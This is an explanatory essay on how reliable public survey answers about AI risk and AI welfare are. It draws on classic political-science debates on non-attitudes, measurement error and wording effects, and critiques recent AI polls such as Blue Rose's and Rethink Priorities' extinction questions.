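# How reliable are stated opinions on AI risk and AI welfare?

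## What does an answer to a survey question measure?

Most of what we know about opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) comes from surveys. Polling firms question the public, academics send questionnaires to AI researchers, and online communities poll their members. Some of these surveys cover AI risk, which here means the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Others cover AI welfare, meaning how well or badly things go for an AI system, if it can fare well or badly at all. Readers usually see the results as a single number. In May 2023, for example, Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos reported that 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation.

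The 61% may be an accurate count of people who expect a disaster, but some of those respondents may never have considered the matter until a pollster raised it. Others may have had that week's headlines in mind, or may agree with most statements a pollster puts to them, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence. Political scientists have argued for sixty years about how to tell such people apart. They have worked mostly with answers about housing, foreign aid and taxes, but their debate is the best available guide to interpreting the AI figures.

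### Forecasts, moral judgements and preferences

"AI will cause human extinction before 2100" is a forecast, so it can be judged by its accuracy, meaning how closely it agrees with what later happens. "It is wrong to make an AI system suffer for no reason" is a moral judgement. It concerns moral status, the property of mattering morally for one's own sake, and no future event will settle it. "Governments should slow the development of AI" is a policy preference. A person may hold it for bad reasons or drop it after learning more, but it is not a forecast, so it cannot be inaccurate.

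Poll questions often fail to separate what people expect to happen from what they want done about it. "Could" only means that something is possible, so a person who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand can honestly agree that AI could threaten civilisation. Someone else might agree as a way of saying that the companies need watching. Quoting the 61% who agreed as a forecast assumes one reading of their answers without saying so.

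Nearly all the research below concerns policy preferences. It seems fairly safe to infer that forecasts of extinction and judgements about machine minds are no more reliable, since most people have had far less practice thinking about these subjects than about taxes.

### Reliability, validity and error

Researchers hope that an answer to a survey question will reveal an attitude, which is a lasting evaluation or belief. *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, by Alwin and Krosnick, defines an attitude as a hidden predisposition to respond favourably or unfavourably to some object. Researchers see only the answers, which can misrepresent the predisposition in several ways.

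Sampling error arises because pollsters interview some people instead of everyone. If a share s of a random sample of n people say yes, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n). If 61% of a thousand people say yes, the margin is three percentage points. Press reports often give only this margin, which does not include non-response bias or measurement error. Non-response bias arises when people who decline a survey differ in opinion from those who answer, and interviewing more willing people does not remove it. Measurement error is the gap between a person's answer and that person's attitude.

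Some measurement error is random. One respondent mishears the question and another ticks the wrong box, but over many people these mistakes roughly cancel, at least on a numerical scale. Other errors shift everyone's answers in the same direction. One example is a wording effect, a change in answers caused by how a question is phrased. Researchers detect wording effects with a split-ballot experiment, in which random halves of a sample get different versions of the question.

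Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when the thing it measures hasn't changed. Its numerical value is the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences between people, so a reliability of 0.4 means that 40% of the variation is real and 60% is noise. Noise makes relationships look weaker than they are, because the correlation between two sets of answers equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If worry about AI and support for regulating it were perfectly correlated, but the question on each had a reliability of 0.4, the answers would correlate at only 0.4, and an analyst might conclude that the two had little to do with each other.

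Validity is the degree to which an answer measures what researchers think it measures. Even a reliable question can lack validity. If respondents always take "AI" to mean chatbots, they may give the same answers every year to a question about future systems, but those answers will be about chatbots.

### People who change sides while the totals stand still

In 1956, 1958 and 1960, the Survey Research Center at the University of Michigan asked the same Americans the same policy questions. This design, called a panel, shows whether individuals change their answers. A repeated cross-section, the usual design in commercial polling, draws new people each time and can show only whether the totals have changed. In the Michigan study, the totals hardly changed even though many people switched sides. On a typical question, about 65% took the same side two years later, compared with the 50% expected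 if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

The political scientist Philip Converse published his analysis of these interviews in 1964. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of the dispute that followed, puts the correlations between a person's answers two years apart at 0.3 to 0.5. The four-year correlations were typically just as high, which is odd if people were changing their minds. If real changes of mind had lowered the two-year correlation to 0.4 and continued at the same pace, the four-year correlation would have been about 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16.

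Converse's explanation was that a share p of the public holds a fixed view on the issue, while everybody else has no view and picks an answer more or less at random to oblige the interviewer. Researchers use the term "non-attitude" for an answer from someone who had no opinion before being asked.

Converse tested the idea that people either hold fixed views or guess. He used the question of whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business, which was the most abstract in the set and had the least stable answers. Under this model, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was guessing, so their 1958 and 1960 answers should have been unrelated. The model predicted a correlation of 0.00, and Converse found 0.004. Those who had not switched would be a mixture of people with fixed views and guessers who had repeated an answer by luck. For them the model predicted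 a correlation of 0.47, and he found 0.49. He estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on the question. The model fitted other issues less well, which he attributed to a small "third force" of people who had really changed their minds.

Converse also argued that the questions were not simply bad. He identified people who cared about an issue by whether they had brought it up unprompted elsewhere in the interview. Their answers to the same questions on that issue were much steadier, almost as steady as party loyalty.

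Studies of what people know support the view that many opinions are thin. Smith cites a 1970s Gallup survey in which 96% of Americans gave an opinion on the importance of a balanced federal budget, but a quarter did not know whether the budget was balanced, and only 3% knew roughly how large the deficit was. Smith doubts, though, that the public divides cleanly into people who hold attitudes and people who guess. Someone who understands a question, has never thought about it and gives a sincere reaction on the spot belongs to neither group, and a great many people probably answer this way on any new subject.

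### The case against the question

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed the Michigan interviews and blamed the questions for the inconsistency in people's answers. His model is y = x + e, where y is the recorded answer, x is the person's attitude, and e is a new error at each interview, caused by vague wording and crude answer categories. Once he estimated e and allowed for it, nearly all the apparent inconsistency disappeared. Converse's account implies that some kinds of people should give especially erratic answers, but Achen found only slight differences. He also pointed out that the Michigan researchers had rewritten their questions before putting them to congressmen, because the simple versions were so hard to answer.

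But both accounts predict the same correlations. Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question. Four hundred have fixed views, half on each side, and the other 600 toss a coin each time they are asked. At the next interview, all 400 people with fixed views repeat their answers, and so do 300 of the coin tossers. So 70% give the same answer, which on an evenly split question is a correlation of 0.4 (twice the share repeating, minus one). The correlation will still be 0.4 after four years or ten, because the first group keeps its views and the second keeps answering at random.

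If all thousand people instead have a fixed opinion, but a vague question leads each of them to the wrong answer about 18% of the time, each person has a 0.70 chance of giving the same answer twice, by being right both times or wrong both times. The correlation is again 0.4 at every interval. In Achen's notation, the correlation is 0.4 whenever x has a variance of 0.4 and e has a variance of 0.6, since 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6) = 0.4.

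Converse's division into switchers and non-switchers does not rescue the matter, at least for evenly split yes-or-no questions. In the population where everyone has an opinion, a person who says yes and then no has been right once and wrong once. So has a person who says no and then yes. Neither is likelier than the other to say yes the third time, so the correlation among switchers is zero here too. Among non-switchers it is 0.57 in both populations. A fourth interview is the first that separates them, as these expected numbers of people show:

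| Answers over four interviews | 400 with fixed views, 600 guessing | 1,000 with opinions, 18% error |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer every time | 475 | 445 |
| Three one way, one the other | 300 | 420 |
| Two each way | 225 | 135 |

Jennifer Hill and Hanspeter Kriesi analysed a four-wave panel. According to Freeder, Lenz and Turney, in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, Hill and Kriesi's results fit Converse's account better than measurement error alone. Few panels on any subject have four waves, and a repeated cross-section can't separate the two explanations. In both of these imaginary populations, 30% of people change their answer between one interview and the next while the total stays the same, so a repeated cross-section would show no change in either.

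### What three interviews can show

Three waves do at least separate noise from lasting change. Suppose the measure has the same reliability at each wave, and people's true attitudes correlate at s₁₂ between waves 1 and 2 and at s₂₃ between waves 2 and 3. The observed correlations are then

- r₁₂ = reliability × s₁₂
- r₂₃ = reliability × s₂₃
- r₁₃ = reliability × s₁₂ × s₂₃

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves

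reliability = r₁₂ · r₂₃ / r₁₃

If answers correlate at 0.64 between adjacent waves and 0.51 between the first and third, reliability is 0.8 and the true attitudes correlate at 0.8 from one wave to the next. The question is a good measure, and some attitudes really changed. If all three correlations are 0.4, reliability is 0.4 and the attitudes appear perfectly stable.

The second result is correct under Achen's assumptions. Under Converse's, it is an average across four hundred people whom the question measures perfectly and six hundred who have no opinion to measure. Converse himself concluded that reliability depends on the respondents as well as the question, because the same question can be perfectly reliable for one set of people and worthless for another.

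*Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items* (Hout and Hastings, 2012) applied the formula to 265 items from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study that interviewed the same people in 2006, 2008 and 2010. Factual items, such as age or schooling, had a median reliability of 0.92. The median was 0.71 for beliefs and values and 0.66 for attitudes, but only 0.49 for racial beliefs. The reliability of ordinary attitude questions is therefore well above 0.4, though about a third of the variation in answers to a typical one is still noise.

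The formula assumes that errors at different interviews are unrelated, and that a person's position at the first wave affects their position at the third only through the second. Hout and Hastings suspect that the recession of those years broke the second assumption for employment. A few of their estimates were above 1, which is impossible for a true reliability, and one was 10. For questions about AI, the assumptions are more likely to fail because of memory. A respondent who remembers her last answer and repeats it to be consistent makes the question look more reliable than it is.

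### Averaging many questions

If vague questions are to blame, asking several and averaging the answers should help, because the errors cancel and the attitude stays. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the gain. For k equally good questions about the same thing, each with reliability ρ,

reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.4 and ten questions, this is 4/4.6, or about 0.87. Ten poor questions make one good measure.

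In 2008, Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder averaged many survey items within broad areas, such as government's role in the economy. They found that preferences were far more stable than any single item had suggested, with the longest scales approaching the stability of party loyalty. People who knew a lot about politics had only modestly more stable preferences than people who knew little, with an average difference in correlation of 0.15. The researchers concluded that most voters have real views on policy and that single questions are a poor measure of those views.

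Freeder and colleagues object that averaging removes random variation whatever its source. In the coin-tossing example, suppose the same four hundred people hold consistent views on all ten questions while six hundred guess at every one. The guessers' averages bunch near the middle, the averages of people with views lie far out on either side, and the ten-question average again correlates at 0.87 over time. A scale can therefore be very stable even when most people have no opinion, because almost all of its stability comes from the minority who do.

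### Answers as samples of considerations

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, argued that most people have a mixture of considerations on an issue, rather than the single attitude or none that both sides had assumed was normal. A consideration is any reason that pushes a person towards one answer. The theory's three axioms are that most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues, that they answer by averaging whichever ones come to mind at that moment, and that chance decides which ones do, though those they have thought about recently are more likely to.

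One of their respondents, a teacher, wanted more government spending when interviewed in May 1987, saying schools were in crisis. A month later the same teacher wanted cuts, saying government had grown too big, and did not mention schools. On this account, the answers differed because different considerations came to mind in each interview, not because the teacher had changed position or was guessing.

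Under such a process, a person with mixed views will often answer the same question differently the second time. If 60% of someone's considerations are in favour and 40% against, and they answer on the first one that comes to mind, the chance of giving the same answer twice is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. Two coin flips would match 50% of the time. If three considerations come to mind and the majority decides, the chance rises to 54%, and with nine it reaches 61%, so more thought makes a torn person's answers more consistent only slowly. Someone whose considerations are split 90% to 10% would repeat their answer 82% of the time, even when answering on a single consideration.

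To test the theory, Zaller and Feldman had interviewers ask people what had gone through their minds as they answered questions on jobs, government services and aid to Black Americans. Between 36% and 48% of respondents, depending on the issue, showed some sign of ambivalence. When interviewers asked people to stop and think before answering, the share rose to about three quarters. The remarks people made just after answering also tended to match their answers, with a correlation of about 0.7.

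That last figure may be too high, since people may produce remarks to justify an answer they have already given. Remarks made before the answer correlated with it at only about 0.4. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of the gap to coding errors, and they concede that the correlations alone do not prove that the thoughts caused the answers. The evidence that most people can see two sides of an issue is stronger than the evidence for exactly how their thoughts produce an answer.

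Their account has the same form as Achen's. The balance of a person's considerations corresponds to x, and the chance involved in which ones come to mind corresponds to e. So if people's considerations stay the same, the correlations between their answers will also stay flat over the years. The two accounts differ on where e comes from. If it comes from vague wording, a clearer question will reduce it, but if people are of two minds, even a perfectly clear question will get different answers on different days. The errors also need not be independent across people. When a week of news about one danger brings the same consideration to millions of minds, the errors shift the total instead of cancelling out.

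The theory also explains wording effects. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans would admit communist reporters to the United States, but 73% would if interviewers first asked them whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia. Having the idea of fair exchange fresh in mind can explain this difference, which Achen's random error cannot.

### Knowing what goes with what

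If vague questions cause the instability, it should appear in everyone's answers, but if the opinions themselves are unstable, it should be worst among people who know least. Earlier researchers used general political quizzes to compare people who knew more with people who knew less, and found differences too small to settle the question. Freeder and colleagues thought the quizzes tested the wrong knowledge. They looked instead at whether people knew which party or candidate stood on which side of each issue, which they called knowing "what goes with what", a phrase from Converse.

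Researchers averaged each person's answers to four economic questions in an American panel, to reduce measurement error, and compared the averages from 1972 and 1976. The two averages correlated at 0.88 among people who had placed the presidential candidates correctly on all four issues in both years, and at 0.36 among those who had placed them correctly on none. General political knowledge made much less difference, with a correlation of 0.57 in the bottom fifth and 0.67 in the top fifth. Only 8% of respondents got all four placements right, while 35% got none.

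Part of this contrast could be an artefact. People who know the parties' positions hold more extreme views, and a wider spread of views raises a correlation by itself. These people may also take more care over surveys. Freeder and colleagues checked for both, and the pattern remained when they measured how much each answer had changed instead of using correlations. The same person also gave steadier answers on issues where they knew the parties' positions than on issues where they didn't.

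Longer scales did not make the answers of less informed respondents stable either. On a 25-item economic scale from the 1990s, the scores of the fifth of respondents with the least general knowledge had a correlation of only 0.52 over four years, up from 0.22 for a single item. If all 25 items had measured one fixed attitude, the correlation would have been 0.88 by the Spearman-Brown formula. Either these respondents' attitudes had shifted over the four years, or their answers to the 25 questions had little in common to begin with. In both cases, it is unlikely that they had a firm economic outlook hidden by clumsy wording.

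People held stable views mainly when they knew their party's position and agreed with it. Those who knew it and disagreed had views that swung widely on most issues, though abortion and marijuana were among the exceptions. After allowing for this, Freeder and colleagues estimate that 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on a typical policy issue. They take no position on whether the party or the view comes first. Some people choose a party because they care about an issue, and others adopt the view from their party.

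This is the strongest evidence in the dispute, and it weakens the claim that bad questions explain most of the instability. But it does not support the pure coin-toss model, since even the least informed group's answers correlated at 0.36.

### What each account implies for AI

Suppose that 61% of respondents, a figure like the one from 2023, say yes to a plain yes-or-no question about whether AI threatens civilisation. If six in ten respondents are guessing, as in the first imaginary population, the result could consist of 31% who firmly believe it, 9% who firmly reject it, and 60% who have no view and divide evenly. If instead everyone has an opinion but gives the opposite answer by mistake 18% of the time, the real majority is about 67%, because random error on a two-way question pulls the result towards 50%. The printed margin of three points includes neither correction, though the first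 lowers the estimate of how many people believe AI threatens civilisation and the second raises it.

Converse would expect many of the answers to be guesses. In his data, answers were less stable when the subject was more remote from daily life. Answers about jobs and race were the most stable, followed by answers about foreign aid, then answers about the role of private enterprise in housing and power. By that standard, answers about AI and employment should be more stable than answers about extinction, and answers about whether a machine can suffer should be the least stable. A panel survey that asked the same people about all three repeatedly could test this.

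An analyst who sides with Achen would try to make the questions more precise. "AI" may mean a chatbot or a machine more capable than any human, and "threaten" doesn't specify when the harm would happen or how severe it would be. On this view, people have opinions about each of those things, and averaging their answers to several precise questions would reveal those opinions.

On Zaller and Feldman's account, precision would help less, because many people can hope for new medicines and fear for their jobs at the same time. The 61% would then reflect the balance of what came to mind in one week, and it would probably have been lower if the pollster had asked about medical research just before. An average over many weeks and many lead-in questions would be more informative than any single result. Another approach, used in deliberative polls, is to find out what people would say after hearing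 the main arguments on both sides.

The theory relies heavily on politicians and the press to explain where people's considerations come from. Zaller later wrote that the fuller version in his 1992 book overlooked less conventional attitudes that elites find harder to shape. Unease about thinking machines, which films and novels fed long before any party had a policy on AI, could be one of those attitudes.

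The findings of Freeder, Lenz and Turney lead to a testable prediction. As long as the main parties have no distinct and familiar positions on AI, most voters lack the knowledge of party positions that goes with stable answers on other issues, so we should expect their answers to change over time. If the parties take clear sides, answers should become more stable, first among people who agree with their own party. Three-wave panels would then show reliability or stability rising, even if respondents had learned nothing more about AI than which side their party was on.

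## How much does wording change what the public says about AI?

Pollsters can measure wording effects without following a panel for years. In a split-ballot experiment, each half of the sample gets a different wording, so any difference between the halves that is too large for chance must come from the wording. Most of the classic experiments are forty to eighty years old. Few pollsters seem to have published any on AI risk, so much of the evidence comes from comparing AI polls that asked similar questions in different words.

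### Agreeing with opposite statements

In the 1970s Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked half of an American sample whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and about 60% agreed. They asked the other half whether social conditions are more to blame than individuals, and about 57% agreed. The halves were chosen at random and should have held the same views, so at least 17% of the public would have agreed with whichever statement they were given.

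Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, ran the same kind of test on 53 rumours and factual claims in the United States and China. Some respondents saw the claim and others saw its denial. For 52 of the 53, more people endorsed the claim when they could do so by agreeing than when they had to reject its denial. Among Chinese respondents, endorsement of the false claim that Barack Obama was born abroad differed by 43 points between the two versions. The effect also appeared for true claims. Of American respondents shown the claim that the FBI director had told Congress about new Clinton emails just before the 2016 election, 64% called it true, but only 22% of those shown the denial called it false. Paying people for correct answers did not remove the bias towards agreeing.

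Their correction is simple. If acquiescence adds as much to one version as it takes from the other, then

- share endorsing the claim = true share + bias
- share rejecting the denial = true share − bias

The average of the two is the true share, and half the difference is the bias. For the FBI question, that gives a true share of 43% and a bias of 21 points. Hill and Roberts acknowledge that they have not tested the assumption of symmetry.

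The size of the bias depends heavily on who answers. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* reran part of the experiment in August 2025. The average gap between versions was 12 points on Lucid, an online marketplace for respondents now owned by Cint, and 5 points on Bovitz–Forthright, a better-run panel. The paper attributes this to inattentive and dishonest respondents, whom attention checks only partly screened out. Some AI polling relies on the same marketplace. For example, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2026) drew its national sample for a survey on AI proposals partly from Cint.

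Suppose 61% of a sample agree that AI threatens civilisation. If the gap between the original and reversed versions of the question were 5 points, the corrected figure would be 58% or 59%. It would be 55% with a 12-point gap, and 40% with a gap as wide as the FBI question's. Nobody can tell which correction applies unless the survey also asks the reversed version.

Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, gave 2,519 Americans from the Bovitz–Forthright panel two nearly opposite statements about AI. Asked whether AI's use in science and technology will improve the average person's life, 45% agreed and 26% disagreed. Asked whether it will make life worse, 35% agreed and 35% disagreed. Optimists therefore lead by 19 points on the first question but are tied with pessimists on the second. The Hill and Roberts correction gives 40% expecting improvement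 and 30% expecting the opposite. This estimate is rough, because the same people answered both questions, and someone who expects AI to help in some ways and hurt in others can sensibly agree with both.

The usual remedy is to replace agree-disagree questions with item-specific ones, whose answer options name the thing measured. In 2010, Willem Saris, Melanie Revilla, Jon Krosnick and Eric Shaeffer compared the two formats in the European Social Survey and found that item-specific questions gave better measurements. This is partly because disagreement is ambiguous. A person who disagrees that AI is "fairly dangerous" may think it harmless or extremely dangerous, and the pollster records the same answer for both. Lelkes and Weiss report in *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015) that the American National Election Study had by then adopted the item-specific format for some questions.

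On subjects that people know well, the format of a question may matter less. The polling firm YouGov split a British sample into random thirds and asked each a different version of a question about government help for Ukraine. In one group, 22% agreed that the government was not doing enough. In another, where the question also mentioned disagreeing, 24% agreed. The last group could choose "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount", and 17% chose "too little".

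Even the labels on a scale can affect people's answers. Kantar, a market research firm, describes one of the few published split-ballot experiments on AI questions in *How to improve survey data reliability by labeling scales*. The firm asked people how experienced and how comfortable they were with AI. Half saw a five-point scale labeled only at the ends, and their answers bunched at the fourth point. These questions were about familiarity with AI, though, not its dangers.

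### Reasons, verbs and earlier questions

Attaching a reason to one side of a question can distort answers more than the agree/disagree format does. YouGov tested three versions of a question about whether Britain should leave the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty on which many respondents had no firm view. When the question included the claim that leaving would give better control of who enters the country, 38% wanted to leave. When it instead included the claim that staying would protect everyone's fundamental rights, 21% wanted to leave. With neutral wording, 20% did. The lead for staying was 3 points in the first version, 40 in the second and 28 in the third.

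The choice of verb also matters. In 1940 Donald Rugg compared two questions about public speeches against democracy. When asked whether the United States should allow them, 62% of respondents said no, but when asked whether it should forbid them, only 46% said yes. Both answers describe the same policy, but "forbid" sounds harsher. Schuman and Presser still found a gap of about 16 points in the 1970s. If the pattern extends to AI, fewer people will support "banning" a kind of system than will say the government should "not allow" it.

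An earlier question can make people's answers to a later one more similar to their first answer, as in the Cold War experiment on communist reporters, or more different from it. Schuman and Presser asked whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion. About 61% said yes when this question came first, but 48% did when it followed one about a serious defect in the baby, perhaps because wanting no more children seemed a weaker reason by comparison. Careful pollsters therefore vary the order. In its *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), Pew Research Center asked about confidence in government and in companies on AI in random order, and reversed the answer options for some respondents.

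Pollsters who test messages find that giving people reasons affects their opinions on AI as well. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave some of their 2,142 American respondents a positive account of AI's environmental effects. Those respondents became more optimistic and less supportive of regulation. They had received new information, so changing their answers need not be an error. But the result suggests that an introduction about AI's benefits could lower support for regulation in an ordinary poll.

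### Opinions on laws that don't exist

In the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in Cincinnati whether Congress should repeal the "1975 Public Affairs Act", which did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. Schuman and Presser got a similar result with real but obscure bills, and the share fell to about a tenth when interviewers explicitly offered "don't know" as an answer. The market researcher Sam Gill famously reported in 1947 that 70% of respondents had given an opinion on the Metallic Metals Act, which he had made up, but Schuman and Presser could not find any documentation for the study and advised treating it as an anecdote.

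In the worst plausible case, about a third of respondents to a poll on an unfamiliar subject offer non-attitudes. Many of them reason from the subject's name, as someone who likes the sound of "public affairs" might. These people may answer in the same direction, in which case their answers would shift the total instead of cancelling out as blind guesses tend to.

Nearly everyone has heard of AI, but many proposals about it will be as unfamiliar to respondents as Bishop's act. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, found that Americans' knowledge of AI was "broad, but not deep". Just under half could correctly judge whether current AI can deceive people. The others may still have views on whether government should test AI for deception, but those views can hardly be based on knowing what AI does now.

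Two questions in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) suggest that poll results can depend heavily on people who have no settled opinion. Asked how they felt about AI's long-term impact on society, 18% of Americans were optimistic, 39% were pessimistic and 29% were not sure. The published figures don't account for the other 14%. Asked whether they were optimistic or pessimistic about AI's "future development", 44% were optimistic, 41% were pessimistic and 15% gave neither answer. Pessimism was nearly the same on both questions, but optimism was more than twice as high on the second. The questions were also worded differently, so the answer options may not explain the whole difference. Still, many people who lean towards optimism appear to say so only when they have to choose.

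### Extinction with and without a list

People tend to choose from the list they are given, even when they are told they can go beyond it. Schuman and Jacqueline Scott showed this in 1987. When they asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, only about 2% mentioned any of four problems that included the quality of public schools. When interviewers read out those four and invited people to name a different one if they preferred, 60% picked one of the four.

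In 2024 the research group Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. It estimated that 9% of the public would name AI. A year earlier, YouGov let people pick up to three causes from a list, and 17% picked AI or robots.

Climate change fell from 58% without a list to 38% with one, so the list did not simply raise every figure. Rethink Priorities points out that nearly all its respondents gave three answers, while YouGov's averaged about two, which should have lowered YouGov's figures. That makes the rise for AI more notable. People may not think of AI until someone mentions it, and then find it plausible, in which case the 17% includes opinions that the list helped create. Or some may think of it but fear looking silly unless they see it listed, in which case the 9% leaves out opinions that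 people already held.

In an earlier poll, of 2,444 Americans in April 2023, Rethink Priorities tried several other questions and compared the results with those of a recent YouGov poll. These results differ from each other more than those of the two British polls do.

| Question | Country and year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name three likely causes of extinction, no list | Britain, 2024 | 9% named AI |
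| Pick up to three causes from a list | Britain, 2023 | 17% picked AI or robots |
| Pick the single likeliest cause from a list | US, 2023 | 4% picked AI |
| How likely is extinction from AI within 10 years? | US, 2023 | 9% at least "moderately likely" |
| How likely is it within 50 years? | US, 2023 | 22% at least "moderately likely" |
| How likely is it, with no time limit? | US, 2023 | 44% "somewhat" or "very likely" |

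These answers need not conflict. A person can think AI is fairly likely to end humanity some day, unlikely to do so within ten years, and less dangerous than nuclear war. So no single row gives "the share of people who believe in AI extinction risk". Asking people to put a number on the risk creates other problems, starting with how they use very small percentages.

Answers about concern are even harder to interpret. In the same YouGov poll, 46% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that AI might end the human race. But when Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in their daily lives about any negative effects of AI, 72% said a little or not at all. People who say they are concerned may mean that they think extinction is likely, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that they often worry about it. Most readers imagine only the last of these when they see that nearly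 half the country is concerned.

### What respondents take "AI" to mean

In 2025 Pew reported that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 10% were more excited than concerned. The same year, Ipsos found that 42% agreed and 41% disagreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". Pew asked about feelings and offered a middle answer, equally concerned and excited, which most of the remaining 40% chose. Ipsos asked people to agree or disagree with a judgement about products.

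In October 2025, the newsletter Second Raven put the Ipsos statement to 500 American adults for *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, then had an AI interviewer ask about their answers to find out what they had in mind. Most had pictured chatbots such as ChatGPT, while others had thought of virtual assistants, search, fitness trackers or something futuristic. About 64% had considered only the effects on individuals, such as saving time. Of this group, 62% agreed that benefits outweigh drawbacks and 10% disagreed. The other 36% had also considered effects on society, such as lost jobs or surveillance, and of these, only 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

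Second Raven concludes that what people had in mind entirely determined their answers. The interviews cannot show that, because they took place after people had answered. A person who already dislikes AI may bring up surveillance to justify a low rating, just as Zaller and Feldman's respondents may have found reasons for answers they had already given. To test the claim, a pollster would have to randomly assign half the sample to think about themselves and the other half to think about society. The rerun also failed to reproduce Ipsos's result, since 50% agreed and 20% disagreed, while Ipsos had found nearly as many people disagreeing as agreeing. Even in the group that thought about society, disagreement exceeded agreement by only 8 points, far short of the five-to-one ratio in Pew's results. Pew's emotional wording and its middle option therefore probably explain a good part of the contrast.

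Other polls do show that people answer differently about AI's effects on themselves and on society. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 49% said AI would be mostly or very risky for society, and 24% said the same for themselves. About 25% expected benefits in each case. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) found that 30% of Americans rated AI's effect on their own lives as positive and 26% as negative. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reported that, in roughly the same weeks, 17% expected a positive impact on the United States over the next decade and 42% a negative one. These two questions also differ in time frame, since YouGov asked about the present and Annenberg about the future.

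Pollsters can define AI for respondents, but the definition also affects the answers. In January 2023, Monmouth University described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and only 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities asked a similar question with more answer options, and 48% expected more good than harm. Monmouth's description may have made people think of hostile machines. The extra options probably mattered too, since the share expecting equal good and harm was 46% in the first poll and 19% in the second.

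FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) asked 250 people to define AI. Some described computation, while others described a sentient, autonomous being. After reading a one-sentence definition of AI as a way of finding patterns in data, 21% said their understanding had changed. A definition gives everyone the same thing to evaluate, but if it presents AI as pattern-finding, the answers may reveal little about people's views of the far more capable systems that most extinction arguments concern. In 2026, Pew asked people what type of AI first comes to mind, which makes it possible to compare the opinions of people who think of different types.

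### A disputed poll

In March 2026, Blue Rose, an American firm that works for Democrats, asked voters which of two aims the government should prioritize in managing AI. Funding new jobs and basic benefits for workers who lose their jobs to AI, "even if that means limiting the amount that American tech companies can profit", got 58%. Giving American tech companies incentives so that America outcompetes the rest of the world, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs", got 20%. The other 22% were not sure.

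The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues in *Polling as Propaganda* that the choice between workers and companies is a false one, because productivity growth raises living standards broadly. It also accuses Blue Rose of priming people with talk of a rigged economy, emphasizing the most alarming results, and designing the whole exercise to find messages that help Democrats. Blue Rose's presentation ends with a script for a political ad claiming that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure that ITIF says has no credible basis.

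The first objection is the strongest. Someone who wants both retraining and innovation can only pick a side or say "not sure". Each option also combines several ideas, so a person might choose the first because it mentions health care. The question is still defensible because both options state a downside, the second includes a popular goal, and choosing between two positions keeps people's tendency to agree with any statement from skewing the results. Answers to a plainer question in the same survey were similar. When Blue Rose asked how government should protect people from AI job losses, 54% chose creating jobs, 17% direct payments and 15% no intervention.

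ITIF's charge of priming is weaker. Blue Rose's question about whether America is "rigged for the elite" comes from a December 2025 survey, three months before the survey that asked about workers and profits. The longer phrases that ITIF quotes are from the firm's commentary, which was shown to readers of the presentation, not survey respondents. ITIF also accuses Blue Rose of selectivity, saying it buried the 44% to 41% split on AI's future beneath the finding that 69% think AI smarter than humans would be mostly harmful. But both figures are on the same slide, and ITIF is selective too. It calls the even split "actual public sentiment" and does not mention the 18% to 39% result from Blue Rose's other question on optimism.

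ITIF also says that Blue Rose mixes fear of AI with general anxiety about the cost of living, and Blue Rose's own numbers give this some support. It found that 52% of respondents were concerned about a job loss in their family within the next year, and 56% were concerned when the question added "because of artificial intelligence". Losing a job to AI is only one way of losing a job, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. Most of the 56% may reflect ordinary job insecurity, with the mention of AI adding a few points.

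A quoted poll result can also omit the alternatives respondents were given. Economic Security Project's *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition* presents the 58% as the share of voters who "agree" that helping displaced workers should be the top priority. Pollsters had asked those voters which of two packages they preferred, not whether they agreed with either.

### Findings that survive rewording

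The expectation that AI will reduce jobs is among the results least affected by question wording. In Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 69% of registered voters asked in December 2025 to agree or disagree that AI will eliminate or reduce job opportunities agreed. If that were mostly acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement is offered, the figure should have fallen sharply in an item-specific question. But when CBS News (2026) asked adults in May whether AI would increase, decrease or have no effect on the number of jobs, 65% said "decrease" and 18% "increase". In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), about seven in ten expected fewer jobs. The three polls differ in date and population, so the small gaps between them are weak evidence of a wording effect.

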